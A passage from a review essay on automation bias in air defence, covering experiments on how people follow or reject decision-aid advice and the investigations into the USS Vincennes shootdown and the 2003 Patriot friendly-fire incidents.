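### Displays for radar aircraft

A trial with crews of AWACS, the US Air Force's airborne radar and control aircraft, measured results that matter more directly in battle. Klein (1993) and several colleagues redesigned the screens used by weapons directors, who guide fighters from the aircraft. Interviews had shown that the directors struggled to judge the relative speeds of friendly and enemy aircraft, and to find a tanker quickly on a crowded screen when a fighter was short of fuel.

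Seventeen weapons directors used the old screens in one session and the new ones in another. They had between 266 and 4,300 hours of experience with the old screens and only four and a half hours of training on the new ones. With the new screens:

- completed enemy strikes fell by 20%
- losses of friendly aircraft fell by 15%
- refuelling in the air rose by 76%

An expert who did not know which screens the directors were using also rated their performance significantly higher with the new ones.

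Enemy strikes and friendly losses both fell, so the directors did not reduce one by letting the other rise, as the TADMUS teams might have done. But Klein reports statistical significance only for the expert's rating. The number of directors who let at least one strike through fell from 12 to 9. Even if no director did worse with the new screens, a change of three in 17 could easily be chance. The trial measured the directors' control of fighters, so it provides little evidence of how they would treat advice from software.

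In *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Situation Awareness for AEW&C Operators*, a master's thesis written with the Swedish manufacturer Saab, Bung Tidblom and Jansson (2021) developed eight concepts for using AI to help fighter controllers and surveillance operators in radar aircraft. The most promising included tools to recognise formations, detect abnormal behaviour and show events on a timeline. Like the TADMUS display, these tools would mainly help operators see what is going on, and leave the choice of response to them.

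### Handing over tracks when the crew is busy

Even with a better display, one person has too many tracks to handle in a large attack. Adaptive automation addresses this by shifting work between the operator and the software during the battle. In 2009 the Dutch researchers Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft proposed it for naval combat systems, with the software taking over tracks as the operator's workload rises.

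The figures from Kaza and colleagues' radar experiment show how much this could gain. Suppose that a person has time for only ten of 15 objects, and that the software takes the other five:

| Who labels the 15 objects | Hostile objects recognised | Other objects mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone, guessing the last five | 75% | 20% |
| Software alone | 81% | 18% |
| Person takes ten, software takes five | 85% | 9% |

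The operator and the software get better results by sharing the work than either could alone, even though the software is less accurate than an unhurried person. The calculation assumes that the software takes a typical mix of objects, so referring the doubtful ones to the operator should improve the results further.

The system also needs a rule for when to take over tracks from the operator. The simplest rule is to count tracks, but ten airliners on their normal routes are less work than three silent aircraft heading for the ship. Measuring how far the operator has fallen behind is closer to the real problem, but by then some of the time to respond has already passed. Under any rule, designers also have to stop tracks from passing back and forth between operator and system when the load hovers around the limit.

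The operator loses some awareness of the tracks the software has taken over. If the software returns five tracks when the attack slackens, an operator who needs 12 seconds for each will take a minute to catch up, which is longer than some engagements allow. If the software can also fire on the tracks it takes over, the crew moves from in the loop to on the loop at the busiest moment. Designers can avoid that by letting the software only identify the tracks and having a person approve each launch, but that person would then be approving shots at tracks they had been too busy to examine.

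## Laboratory experiments: wrong advice, time pressure and possible remedies

The display trials with naval crews did not establish whether officers would notice a wrong label on the screen. Laboratory experiments can test this directly, because the researchers choose when the advice is wrong. Participants followed some of the bad advice but also ignored a lot of good advice, and a remedy for one problem can make the other worse. Most participants were students or online volunteers who lost nothing by making a mistake, so the experiments are better evidence of what makes people rely on an aid than of how often a trained crew would follow a wrong label.

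### Targeting and combat identification

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people choose which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. An aid either organised the information for them or recommended a choice, and it was right 60% or 80% of the time. Correct support made people faster. When the 80% aid was wrong, accuracy fell further for people given recommendations than for those given only organised information. With the 60% aid, mistakes in either form of support lowered accuracy. A likely reason for the difference at 80% is that people given only organised information still have to look through it before acting, so they have a chance to notice a mistake.

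Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust in and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied an infantry equivalent of the silent track. Their 24 participants used a simulated rifle-mounted device that queried a target's transponder and showed "unknown" if it received no reply. The "unknown" signal correctly indicated an enemy 67% or 80% of the time. Participants who knew the figure adjusted their reliance on the signal more appropriately than those who had to work it out from experience. An air defence crew is in much the same position as the second group when its console shows "no IFF reply" but not what share of silent tracks turn out to be friendly.

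Cummings (2004) argued in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* that people tend not to look for contrary evidence once a computer has offered a solution, and that short deadlines can make this worse. The paper mainly reviews earlier evidence and does not isolate the effect of a deadline, but its argument has shaped much of the later debate about military decision aids.

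### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a task like air defence. About 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an enemy, using a guide to three features, such as the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with no time limit, they did ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft. In most of these rounds, after the participant answered, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" gave an opinion, and the participant could change the answer. The researchers chose at random whether the opinion was right, so it was right about half the time.

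Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, which the researchers measured with quiz questions and questions about familiarity and experience. In the fitted model, people with the least background switched 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

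Few participants were at the upper end of that curve. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to nearly 0.9, and only 25 of the 9,000 got both quiz questions fully right. Switching also does not always indicate automation bias, since someone who changes a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. Among participants who had done badly during practice, those with more AI background were better at telling which advice to take. Their accuracy in such cases rose from around 50% to nearly 70%.

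The participants also found the task very hard. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, when guessing would have averaged 2.5. People who do little better than chance have good reason to take advice. Those who got every practice aircraft right switched their answer on the AI's advice 18% of the time, against more than 25% for those who got none right. Trained operators should resemble the first group more than the second, so the average for the public probably overstates how readily a crew would switch.

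### The same task at West Point

A later study supports that expectation. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and compared them with 702 participants from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the five easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the survey participants.

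Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice alone, the researchers' model gave rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. The gap remained after they adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. In this smaller sample, background in AI had no detectable effect, although the model tested only for a straight-line relationship and would have missed a curved one.

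Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including lessons about AI, may explain the difference, but they did not test this. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, and a practice score based on five aircraft is too crude to adjust fully for skill. The surveys were also three years apart. The cadets earned a tiny amount of course credit for taking part, and faced no greater consequences for a wrong identification than the public did.

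The study also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% and 45.1% respectively. These rates seem to count some agreement as rejection. Four of the nine conditions had advice from an AI, so 236 cadets would see it about 524 times in five rounds. The published comparison covers 516 rounds, which must be nearly all of them, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice. This problem does not affect the finding about wrong advice, but the experiment gives no usable estimate of how often cadets ignored advice that would have corrected them.

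Some of the automation bias reported in the experiment may be ordinary willingness to accept a second opinion, whether from a person or a machine. Cadets switched about as often for a human analyst (6.1%) as for an AI (6.5%), and the matched members of the public also treated the two much alike.

### Time pressure and the order of advice

Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave people less time but also hid one of the three features completely, so the increase may come from the missing evidence rather than the shorter deadline.

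Three experiments that varied the time itself got results that look contradictory until one considers when the advice appeared. Mastrianni and colleagues, whose study of emergency medicine came up earlier, summarise them:

| Experiment | Task | When the advice came | Effect under time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues | Predicting students' results | At the start | People stayed closer to wrong advice |
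| Cao and colleagues | Spatial reasoning and counting | After a first answer | People were less willing to accept advice |
| Swaroop and colleagues | Choosing a medicine | Before or after a first answer | Advice at the start gave faster answers with similar accuracy |

The likely explanation is that people in a hurry stick with whatever came first. A shorter deadline would then make them rely more on advice they saw before answering, but defend an answer they gave before seeing the advice. This explanation is not established, because the tasks also differed between the experiments and the participants were not experts. It does fit the naval studies of threat assessment, in which experienced officers explained away data that conflicted with their first impression of an aircraft.

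In air defence, the software often labels a track before an operator has looked at it, so a shorter deadline should make the operator more likely to follow a wrong label. If the aid interrupts after the operator has already formed a view, a shorter deadline would instead make the operator more likely to ignore correct advice.

Professionals can also over-rely on advice when they have plenty of time. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested 32 airline pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to choose a new airport in three situations: an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the closure of their destination. The advice misled pilots when their destination closed, although they were under no time pressure. The heart attack was by far the most urgent situation, and 31 of the 32 pilots chose the same airport, including seven of the eight who had no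 AI. It was both the closest airport and the software's choice, so following the software and ignoring it led to the same decision.

Pilots used less of the display in the urgent case. Those with AI support tended to check only the first airport on the list, even in a version that sorted airports by flying time and made no recommendation. A list of tracks or weapons can influence a hurried operator in the same way, whatever the designer meant the order to show.

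Advice can also come too late to be used. In Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment, clinicians heard a case description of about 90 seconds and then had 30 seconds to finish their treatment decisions. The recommendation appeared at the end of the description. In about a third of the decisions, the clinician answered and moved on to the next case before seeing the recommendation. An air defence aid that waits for more radar updates will be more accurate, but the crew may have stopped looking for advice by then.

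### The cost of ignoring good advice

The same experiment shows how much good advice experts can leave unused. Mastrianni and colleagues deliberately made three of every 12 recommendations wrong. Counting only the decisions in which clinicians answered first and then saw a recommendation that contradicted them gives:

| First answer and recommendation | Decisions | What the clinicians did |
|---|---|---|
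| Clinician wrong, recommendation right | 66 | Switched in 15, kept the wrong answer in 51 |
| Clinician right, recommendation wrong | 31 | Kept the right answer in 29, switched in 2 |

The clinicians resisted 94% of the bad advice but accepted only 23% of the good advice. The recommendations were right 75% of the time, while the clinicians who received them were right in about two-thirds of their decisions, so they would have done better by following every recommendation. They would still have scored very well in an evaluation that measured only automation bias.

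In the earlier example of 100 tracks, an operator working alone gets 85 right and the aid gets 90. Both are right on 77, so the aid could correct the operator on 13 tracks and mislead the operator on eight. An operator who behaved like the clinicians would accept about three of the 13 corrections and resist nearly all of the bad advice. The team would then get about 87 tracks right, three fewer than the aid alone. Rejecting correct advice can do as much harm as automation bias. An operator may shoot down an airliner after overruling a correct "friend" label, or let a missile through after overruling a correct "hostile" label.

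The clinicians had reasons for caution. The researchers had warned them that the system could make mistakes but not how often, had not explained how the model was built, and had mostly chosen borderline cases. Twelve of the 35 participants said they ignored the recommendations, some because the system might be wrong and others because they thought such decisions depend on things it could not take into account. One trainee surgeon expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI in a real emergency, with no way to judge its accuracy. Junior air defence operators may feel the same, so those who resist advice in a simulator may not do so on duty.

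### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This stops the advice from shaping their first look at the evidence, and if the two answers differ, they know that at least one is wrong. Some of the pilots compared it to good practice in the cockpit, where a captain who wants the first officer's honest opinion should not state a preference first.

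Zhang and colleagues say such techniques are effective at getting people to think but unpopular with users. Mastrianni and colleagues note a more serious drawback. The techniques can reduce acceptance of both right and wrong advice. The clinicians' figures show how large that reduction can be, since most of the clinicians had reached an answer before the recommendation appeared. However, no group saw the recommendation first, so the experiment cannot show how much of their resistance came from answering first.

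Making an independent first judgement also takes time. Kaza and colleagues' volunteers needed 9 to 15 seconds to classify one object on a simulated radar screen. In the earlier example of a missile flying at 600 m/s, the crew has 26 seconds to decide, so a first judgement would leave 11 to 17 seconds for reading the advice and settling any disagreement. If the crew also wants time for a second shot, it has 9 seconds to decide, and the first judgement would use up all of it.

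A crew therefore cannot apply this remedy to every track in a large attack, but could use it for the few doubtful tracks that the software refers to a person under Kaza and colleagues' method.

### Showing confidence

A confidence score can help the operator decide where to spend that time. According to Zhang and colleagues, several experiments have found that showing a model's confidence helps people judge when to rely on it. The scores have to be well calibrated, but models can be wrong with high confidence. An inflated score, such as one produced by counting a silent transponder twice, would direct the operator's attention away from the track that most needed checking.

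People also respond to general claims about an aid's quality. In half of the advised rounds at West Point, the researchers described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training", and in the other half as still in testing. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for the adviser described as tested. Both advisers were right half the time, so cadets gained nothing by deferring to that one. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, and it would be a sensible habit if such descriptions were accurate. A crew told in training that its new aid is "proven" may likewise follow it more readily before anyone knows how it performs in that crew's sector.

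Among the remedies, a confidence score is probably the quickest to use during an engagement, because an operator can read one number in about a second. Acting on a low score takes longer because the operator then has to examine the track. The operator saves that time on tracks with high scores, provided those scores are accurate.

### Explaining the advice

Explanations have a poorer record than confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues report mixed results. In several experiments, explanations made people, including experts, trust wrong advice more, though some experiments found less over-reliance. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that explanations may help more on difficult or highly rewarded tasks, where studying them is worth the effort. Air defence is difficult and the stakes are high, but an operator with a few seconds left may not have time to study an explanation.

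Seventeen of the 32 pilots wanted to know exactly what the system's figures included, such as whether the fuel left on arrival counted the final reserve. An air defence operator might similarly need to know whether "four interceptors left" includes two that another unit is about to fire. A designer can answer such questions through training or a short label, with almost no loss of time. Fewer pilots wanted the explanations researchers usually provide. Three wondered why the system had made a particular recommendation, and four wondered how it weighted its criteria.

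People can still overlook a factor even when they know an aid leaves it out. The researchers told every pilot that the software used only the information in its table, which did not include air traffic. When the destination closed, the software recommended a nearby airport that many other aircraft would also divert to. Six of the eight pilots who saw recommendations without earlier support chose that airport and did not consider the traffic.

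A written explanation also takes time to read. At a normal reading speed of 240 words a minute, 40 words take 10 seconds, which is more than a third of a 26-second budget, and the operator still has to compare them with the track. Full explanations make more sense in quiet periods and in reviews after an engagement.

### Training with planted errors

People who have seen an aid fail may check it more carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Users of a consistently accurate aid may therefore stop checking it, and instructors could counter this by letting crews experience its mistakes.

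In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. The clearest result was that participants who had met occasional failures of the aid in training later checked more of the information needed to verify its advice. The training did not ensure that they rejected a wrong diagnosis, but the experiment was small and included few wrong diagnoses, so a modest improvement in rejecting them could easily have gone unnoticed.

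The West Point result is limited evidence for training. The cadets had studied military technology and decision-making, but the researchers did not compare cadets with and without lessons about AI errors. That comparison would be fairly easy to run, as would a version with serving air defence crews, who have much more experience of real tracks.

The checking that training encourages takes time during an engagement. Someone who needs 12 seconds to examine an object, as Kaza and colleagues' volunteers did, can check only two tracks in 26 seconds. The training therefore has to teach crews both that labels can be wrong and which ones to check. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because a crew that has practised with obviously absurd labels may learn to reject only those and miss a plausible error.

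### Information without a recommendation

The last remedy is to give people better information and leave the decision to them. The study of pilots compared four versions of a display, all of which showed the surrounding airports in a table with weather, runway and fuel data. The first had no AI, and the second added recommendations when something went wrong. The third marked possible problems in colour, both during normal flight and after something went wrong, but recommended nothing. The fourth gave hints during normal flight and recommendations once something went wrong. Eight pilots used each version.

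| Version | Chose the crowded airport without considering traffic | Average time saved after the engine failure |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 s |
| Hints | 4 of 8 | 99 s |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 119 s |

Pilots with recommendations overlooked the traffic significantly more often than pilots with no AI. The table also suggests that hints are safer than recommendations, but the difference between six and four out of eight could easily be chance. By a standard one-sided test, a gap at least that large would occur about 30% of the time if the two versions were equally good.

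The hints did not slow the pilots down. After the engine failure, pilots who had only hints decided about as fast as those with recommendations, and pilots with any of the three AI versions were faster than those without AI. After the heart attack, pilots with hints followed by recommendations were on average 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Many of the faster pilots had used the hints during normal flight to pick an airport for a possible emergency. The recommendation then confirmed a plan they already had, whereas the others first had to check it.

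A crew on watch could prepare in the same way by learning which airliners are due and deciding what it would do about an aircraft approaching from a given direction. The benefit may disappear if the attack is unlike anything the crew prepared for. When the destination closed, the pilots' plans for an urgent landing nearby were of little use, and no version was clearly faster than another.

In the medical experiment, Mastrianni and colleagues directly compared an AI display that gave only information with one that also gave recommendations, and could not show that either was better. Recommendations seemed to help when each display was compared with no AI. The clinicians' odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no AI. With information alone they were 1.26 times as high as with no AI, but that increase could be chance. Neither display made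 the clinicians slower, though both decision periods were far longer than many air defence engagements allow.

It is also unclear how much of the clinicians' improvement came from the recommendations. Final answers were right 64% to 68% of the time with recommendations and about 55% of the time with no AI. But only 16 of 408 decisions (about 4%) changed from wrong to right after a recommendation appeared. The researchers also found no sign that decisions were better after right recommendations than after wrong ones, as they should have been if the clinicians were following the advice. Chance or differences between the cases may account for part of the gain.

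Even so, the two experiments are compatible. On their own, the clinicians were right in little more than half of the borderline cases they faced, while the aid was right in three out of four, so they had more to gain than to lose from its advice. In the case that misled the pilots, the aid lacked the one fact that mattered, and seven of the eight pilots without AI avoided the mistake. A recommendation is useful when the aid is more accurate than the person, and harmful when the person stops using knowledge that the aid lacks. In air defence, an aid is more likely to help with a ballistic missile on a predictable path, and more likely to do harm with an aircraft whose behaviour makes sense only to someone who knows the local traffic.

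The Mars landing experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, described earlier, tried to get the benefit of both information and advice by showing the information first. This order helped volunteers recognise when the AI failed. The AI failed in 40% of the cases in one phase of the study and in none in the other. Some volunteers had to answer questions about each piece of information before continuing, which would be impractical during an attack but could be part of a handover between watches.

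Information can also steer people without recommending anything. In the airport closure case, the pilots' display marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including one of the better choices. Pilots without the colours dismissed the wet runways as harmless or did not mention them. Many pilots with the colours also considered the runways safe but found the red hard to ignore, and one said it made the crowded airport look more attractive. An air defence display that marks every track with a silent transponder in red could have the same effect, even in a sector where two-thirds of those tracks are friendly.

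## Accident investigations: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Laboratory volunteers lose nothing when they accept a wrong label, so accidents are important evidence of what trained crews do when lives are at stake. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with some 290 people on board. In 2003 US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Too much trust in the machine describes the Tornado case fairly well, but not the Vincennes, where the machine had the right data and the crew acted on something else.

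### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after the admiral who led it, reconstructs the shooting from testimony and the ship's data tapes. The cruiser's Aegis system recorded the aircraft's position and IFF replies second by second, and many of the operators' button presses.

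At 06:43 GMT on 3 July, the Vincennes and a frigate opened fire on Iranian gunboats. Four minutes later, Iran Air 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and American intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
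|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away at 900 ft, with an IFF code of the kind airliners use | Labelled the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | About 40 miles away | Sent the first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft, same IFF code | Reported a military IFF code and an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | Told headquarters the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
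| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 ft | Held fire and repeated the warnings |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft, then 14 miles, 12,000 ft | Began to report that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54:05 | Under 12 miles, above 12,000 ft, 380 knots | The captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 ft | The first missile hit |

The first label came from a standing order that applied to any track leaving Iran, so it contained no information about this particular aircraft. At 06:51 an officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial flight. The captain, Will Rogers, acknowledged this by raising a hand, but the identification did not change.

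Rogers had known of the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire, and he had been fighting the gunboats throughout. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear threw books and equipment off the consoles. Rogers held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away because the ship had detected no radar emissions that would confirm it was a fighter. He could not let it come much closer than 10 miles, where the ship's defences became less effective and the aircraft would be within range to launch a missile.

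### How the crew came to see an F-14

The identification supervisor had read a military IFF code, 1100, on a separate indicator used to query aircraft. American intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14s. The indicator received replies from a particular area, which the operator had to move by hand to follow an aircraft. The supervisor selected the airliner while it was over the runway and did not move the area for almost 90 seconds. By then the airliner was well away from Bandar Abbas, but the indicator was still set to receive replies from there.

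The investigators thought a military aircraft on the ground there had probably sent the code. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry radio signals unusually far. Aegis matched IFF replies to tracks before showing them on the main consoles, and it never matched a military code to this track. But the supervisor announced an F-14 over the internal voice network, and another operator typed "F-14" beside the track on the large shared screen, where the supervisor's mistake looked like any other information.

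The reports of a descent are harder to explain. Several operators remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet and 445 knots when the captain fired, but it never descended before the missile hit. One supervisor's memory of 7,800 feet matched the height of the wreckage 33 seconds after the hit.

The officer who reported the descent most insistently had the correct altitude on a console. The investigators suggested that the officer may have called out falling ranges that others took for altitudes, or mixed up range and altitude on the screen. Medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new data to fit it. Liebhaber and Feher's naval participants treated conflicting cues in a similar way.

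Three other crew members supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but it is unclear whether they reached that conclusion independently. If they were repeating what they had heard, their agreement added no evidence of a descent.

The air warfare adviser sitting beside Rogers passed on the report of a descent without checking it. The correct altitude was on the console in front of the adviser, and reading it would have taken a second or two. Rogers had 20 to 30 seconds between the first such report and his decision, which was enough time for the check. However, the adviser was also handling radio reports to headquarters, and the officer who should have provided a second check was inexperienced. The large screens could not show altitude.

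### Why this was not obedience to a machine

The Vincennes shootdown was not a case of automation bias. Aegis had correct altitude and IFF data, and it did not identify the aircraft as an F-14 or recommend firing. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's information alone.

Judging by the record of button presses, the system also does not appear to have rushed the operators. One operator pressed the button to request a missile guidance radar more than 20 times without effect, because a colleague had not completed the authorisation. That colleague kept pressing "engage" when the system required a choice of weapon, and did not choose one until three seconds after the captain had turned the key.

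The equipment still contributed, because the false report would have been easier to challenge if a display had shown whether the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large screens and asked the Navy to make the IFF indicator follow the selected track automatically. The Navy's TADMUS programme later built a display that showed each track's altitude history.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this unlikely. Crowe argued that without the F-14 report, the track would still have been an unidentified aircraft closing on a ship in combat, and Rogers would have had to treat it much the same way.

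Crowe's argument is plausible as an account of the captain's reasoning, but it gives too much weight to weak evidence. The Vincennes was about a mile from the centre line of the air route to Dubai, so an airliner on that route would naturally fly towards it. The lack of a reply to the warnings was also weak evidence. American ships sent five warnings on a military distress frequency and four on the international civil one, which the investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor during the climb. An airliner was nearly as likely as an attacker to fly towards the ship or leave the warnings unanswered. The aircraft's steady climb along an air route with a civil IFF code was better evidence, but it did not reach Rogers.

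### The Tornado and the wrong symbol

On the night of 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, apparently coming straight at them. They queried its IFF, received no reply and fired in self-defence. Their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both crew members.

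The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry. Patriot's software classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered many types from around the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

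The crew had about one minute to decide, which is longer than several of the time budgets worked out earlier. But they had few independent ways to check the symbol:

- **Encrypted IFF.** The battery's equipment for this mode, known as Mode 4, was working. The Tornado's was not, most likely because of a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.
- **Unencrypted IFF.** All coalition aircraft used a second mode, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.
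- **Other units.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and did not have the wider picture of aircraft in the area.
- **The flight path.** If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The query to the Tornado was a weak check on the software because it largely repeated evidence that the software had already used. The aircraft's failed transponder had helped to produce the hostile label, and the lack of a reply then seemed to confirm it. Loading the Mode 1 codes might have given the crew separate evidence, although the board did not establish that the Tornado would have answered in that mode.

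The crew could have waited, but that would have meant doing nothing while a missile seemed to be flying at their radar, which is easy to overlook in hindsight. The rules allowed them to fire, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training had covered generic threats more than the particular threats in Iraq, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

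### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

The second shooting, in April, happened after commanders had tried to add a human check. Hawley (2017) describes the shooting in *Patriot Wars*. Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist, co-wrote *The Human Side of Automation* and led a human-factors study of Patriot after the war.

After the loss of the Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Commanders wanted this step so that they could take a second look at each target.

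Interference between radars then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a possible shot. One of the batteries was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired as soon as a launcher became available.

The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight. There was no ballistic missile for it to hit, and according to Hawley the seeker found the F/A-18. The pilot died. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

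The director either did not know that the battery was in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Headquarters acted as though a person still had to approve the shot, while the battery was set to fire unless a person stopped it. The added check failed because the person using it did not realise that "ready" also meant "fire". A clearer display of the battery's mode, or a separate launch command, would have addressed that mistake more directly than advice to distrust the software.

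An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight. The crews in both shootings had done what the Army trained them to do, and the chance to stop an engagement during a missile's short flight is a weak safeguard when everyone has learned to trust the track.

### Hawley's explanation

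Hawley traces the problem to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Nearly full automation made sense there, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft of all kinds, where identification is much less certain. The automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement without taking it over entirely.

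When the Army fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. The 1991 Gulf War changed attitudes, because ballistic missiles left too little time for people to control each step and the Army regarded Patriot's performance as a success. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley says the Army became complacent, then reduced its crews' experience and training.

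That training relied on what the Army's board called "rote drills". Operators learned procedures well enough to join a crew, but had little practice with ambiguous cases in which the software might be wrong. In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into a fully automatic one, regardless of the regulations on human control, because the person at the console adds no independent judgement.

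Hawley had set out many of these dangers in a 1992 working paper. A warrant officer on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley's account is therefore not just hindsight, though he says that his field can predict the kinds of error far better than their number or timing.

More training may not be enough. Monitoring a system that is nearly always right is tiring, and operators who have stopped controlling it take time to regain situation awareness when something goes wrong. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley says it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and is no longer sure what adequate training for it would be.

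If people are inherently poor at the task, making crews more expert, as recommended, can only reduce the errors, and designers would have to change the task as well. Hawley wants developers to test how people work with a system early enough to redesign it, and crews to practise hard cases until they know when to trust it. He also accepts that a large missile attack may require near-autonomous operation, since operators who interfere too much could let missiles through.

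The Army has since taught crews to question the software's classifications and added oversight of engagements. Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer and that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. The test incidents are useful evidence because they do not depend on the circumstances of the two wartime shootings, but Hawley gives no error rates.

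### Identification, isolation and software

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, attributed the 2003 Patriot accidents only partly to trust in the software. It put the poor performance of Mode 4 IFF first among the shortfalls. Training exercises had already revealed the problem, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that the links between Patriot and other air defence systems were too weak to combine their tracks, which could leave a battery largely on its own.

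The panel's third criticism was closer to Hawley's. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but crews in Iraq faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. At that ratio, crews can have good reason to doubt an alert even from very accurate software. If the software recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false missile labels, and nearly a third of all its missile labels would be wrong.

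With around 60 Patriot units in the area, several could also observe the same aircraft, which increased the chances of an error. The same panel judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units fired at all nine missiles, with eight successful engagements and a probable ninth, so a remedy that slowed every shot would have weakened that defence. After the second shooting, the Air Force required its own authorisation for every Patriot engagement. Hawley says this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to request authorisation.

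Ding (2024) places the main fault earlier, in software development. In case studies that include both the Vincennes and Patriot, Ding argues that choices by procurement officials and contractors shaped how software contributed to the accidents. In Ding's view, Patriot's malfunction resulted from a disconnect between users and developers, and a better organisational culture in the Army would not have prevented it. This explanation fits the overly broad missile criteria better than it fits the missing communications equipment and unloaded codes, which better software would not have delivered to the battery.

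These explanations differ mainly on what to fix first. The British board said that a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the Tornado engagement. It thought that a delay would probably have prevented it too, and that a wider air picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who announced the findings, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Automation bias can contribute to such an accident even when other causes are easier to remove.

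### Do doctrine and training explain the difference?

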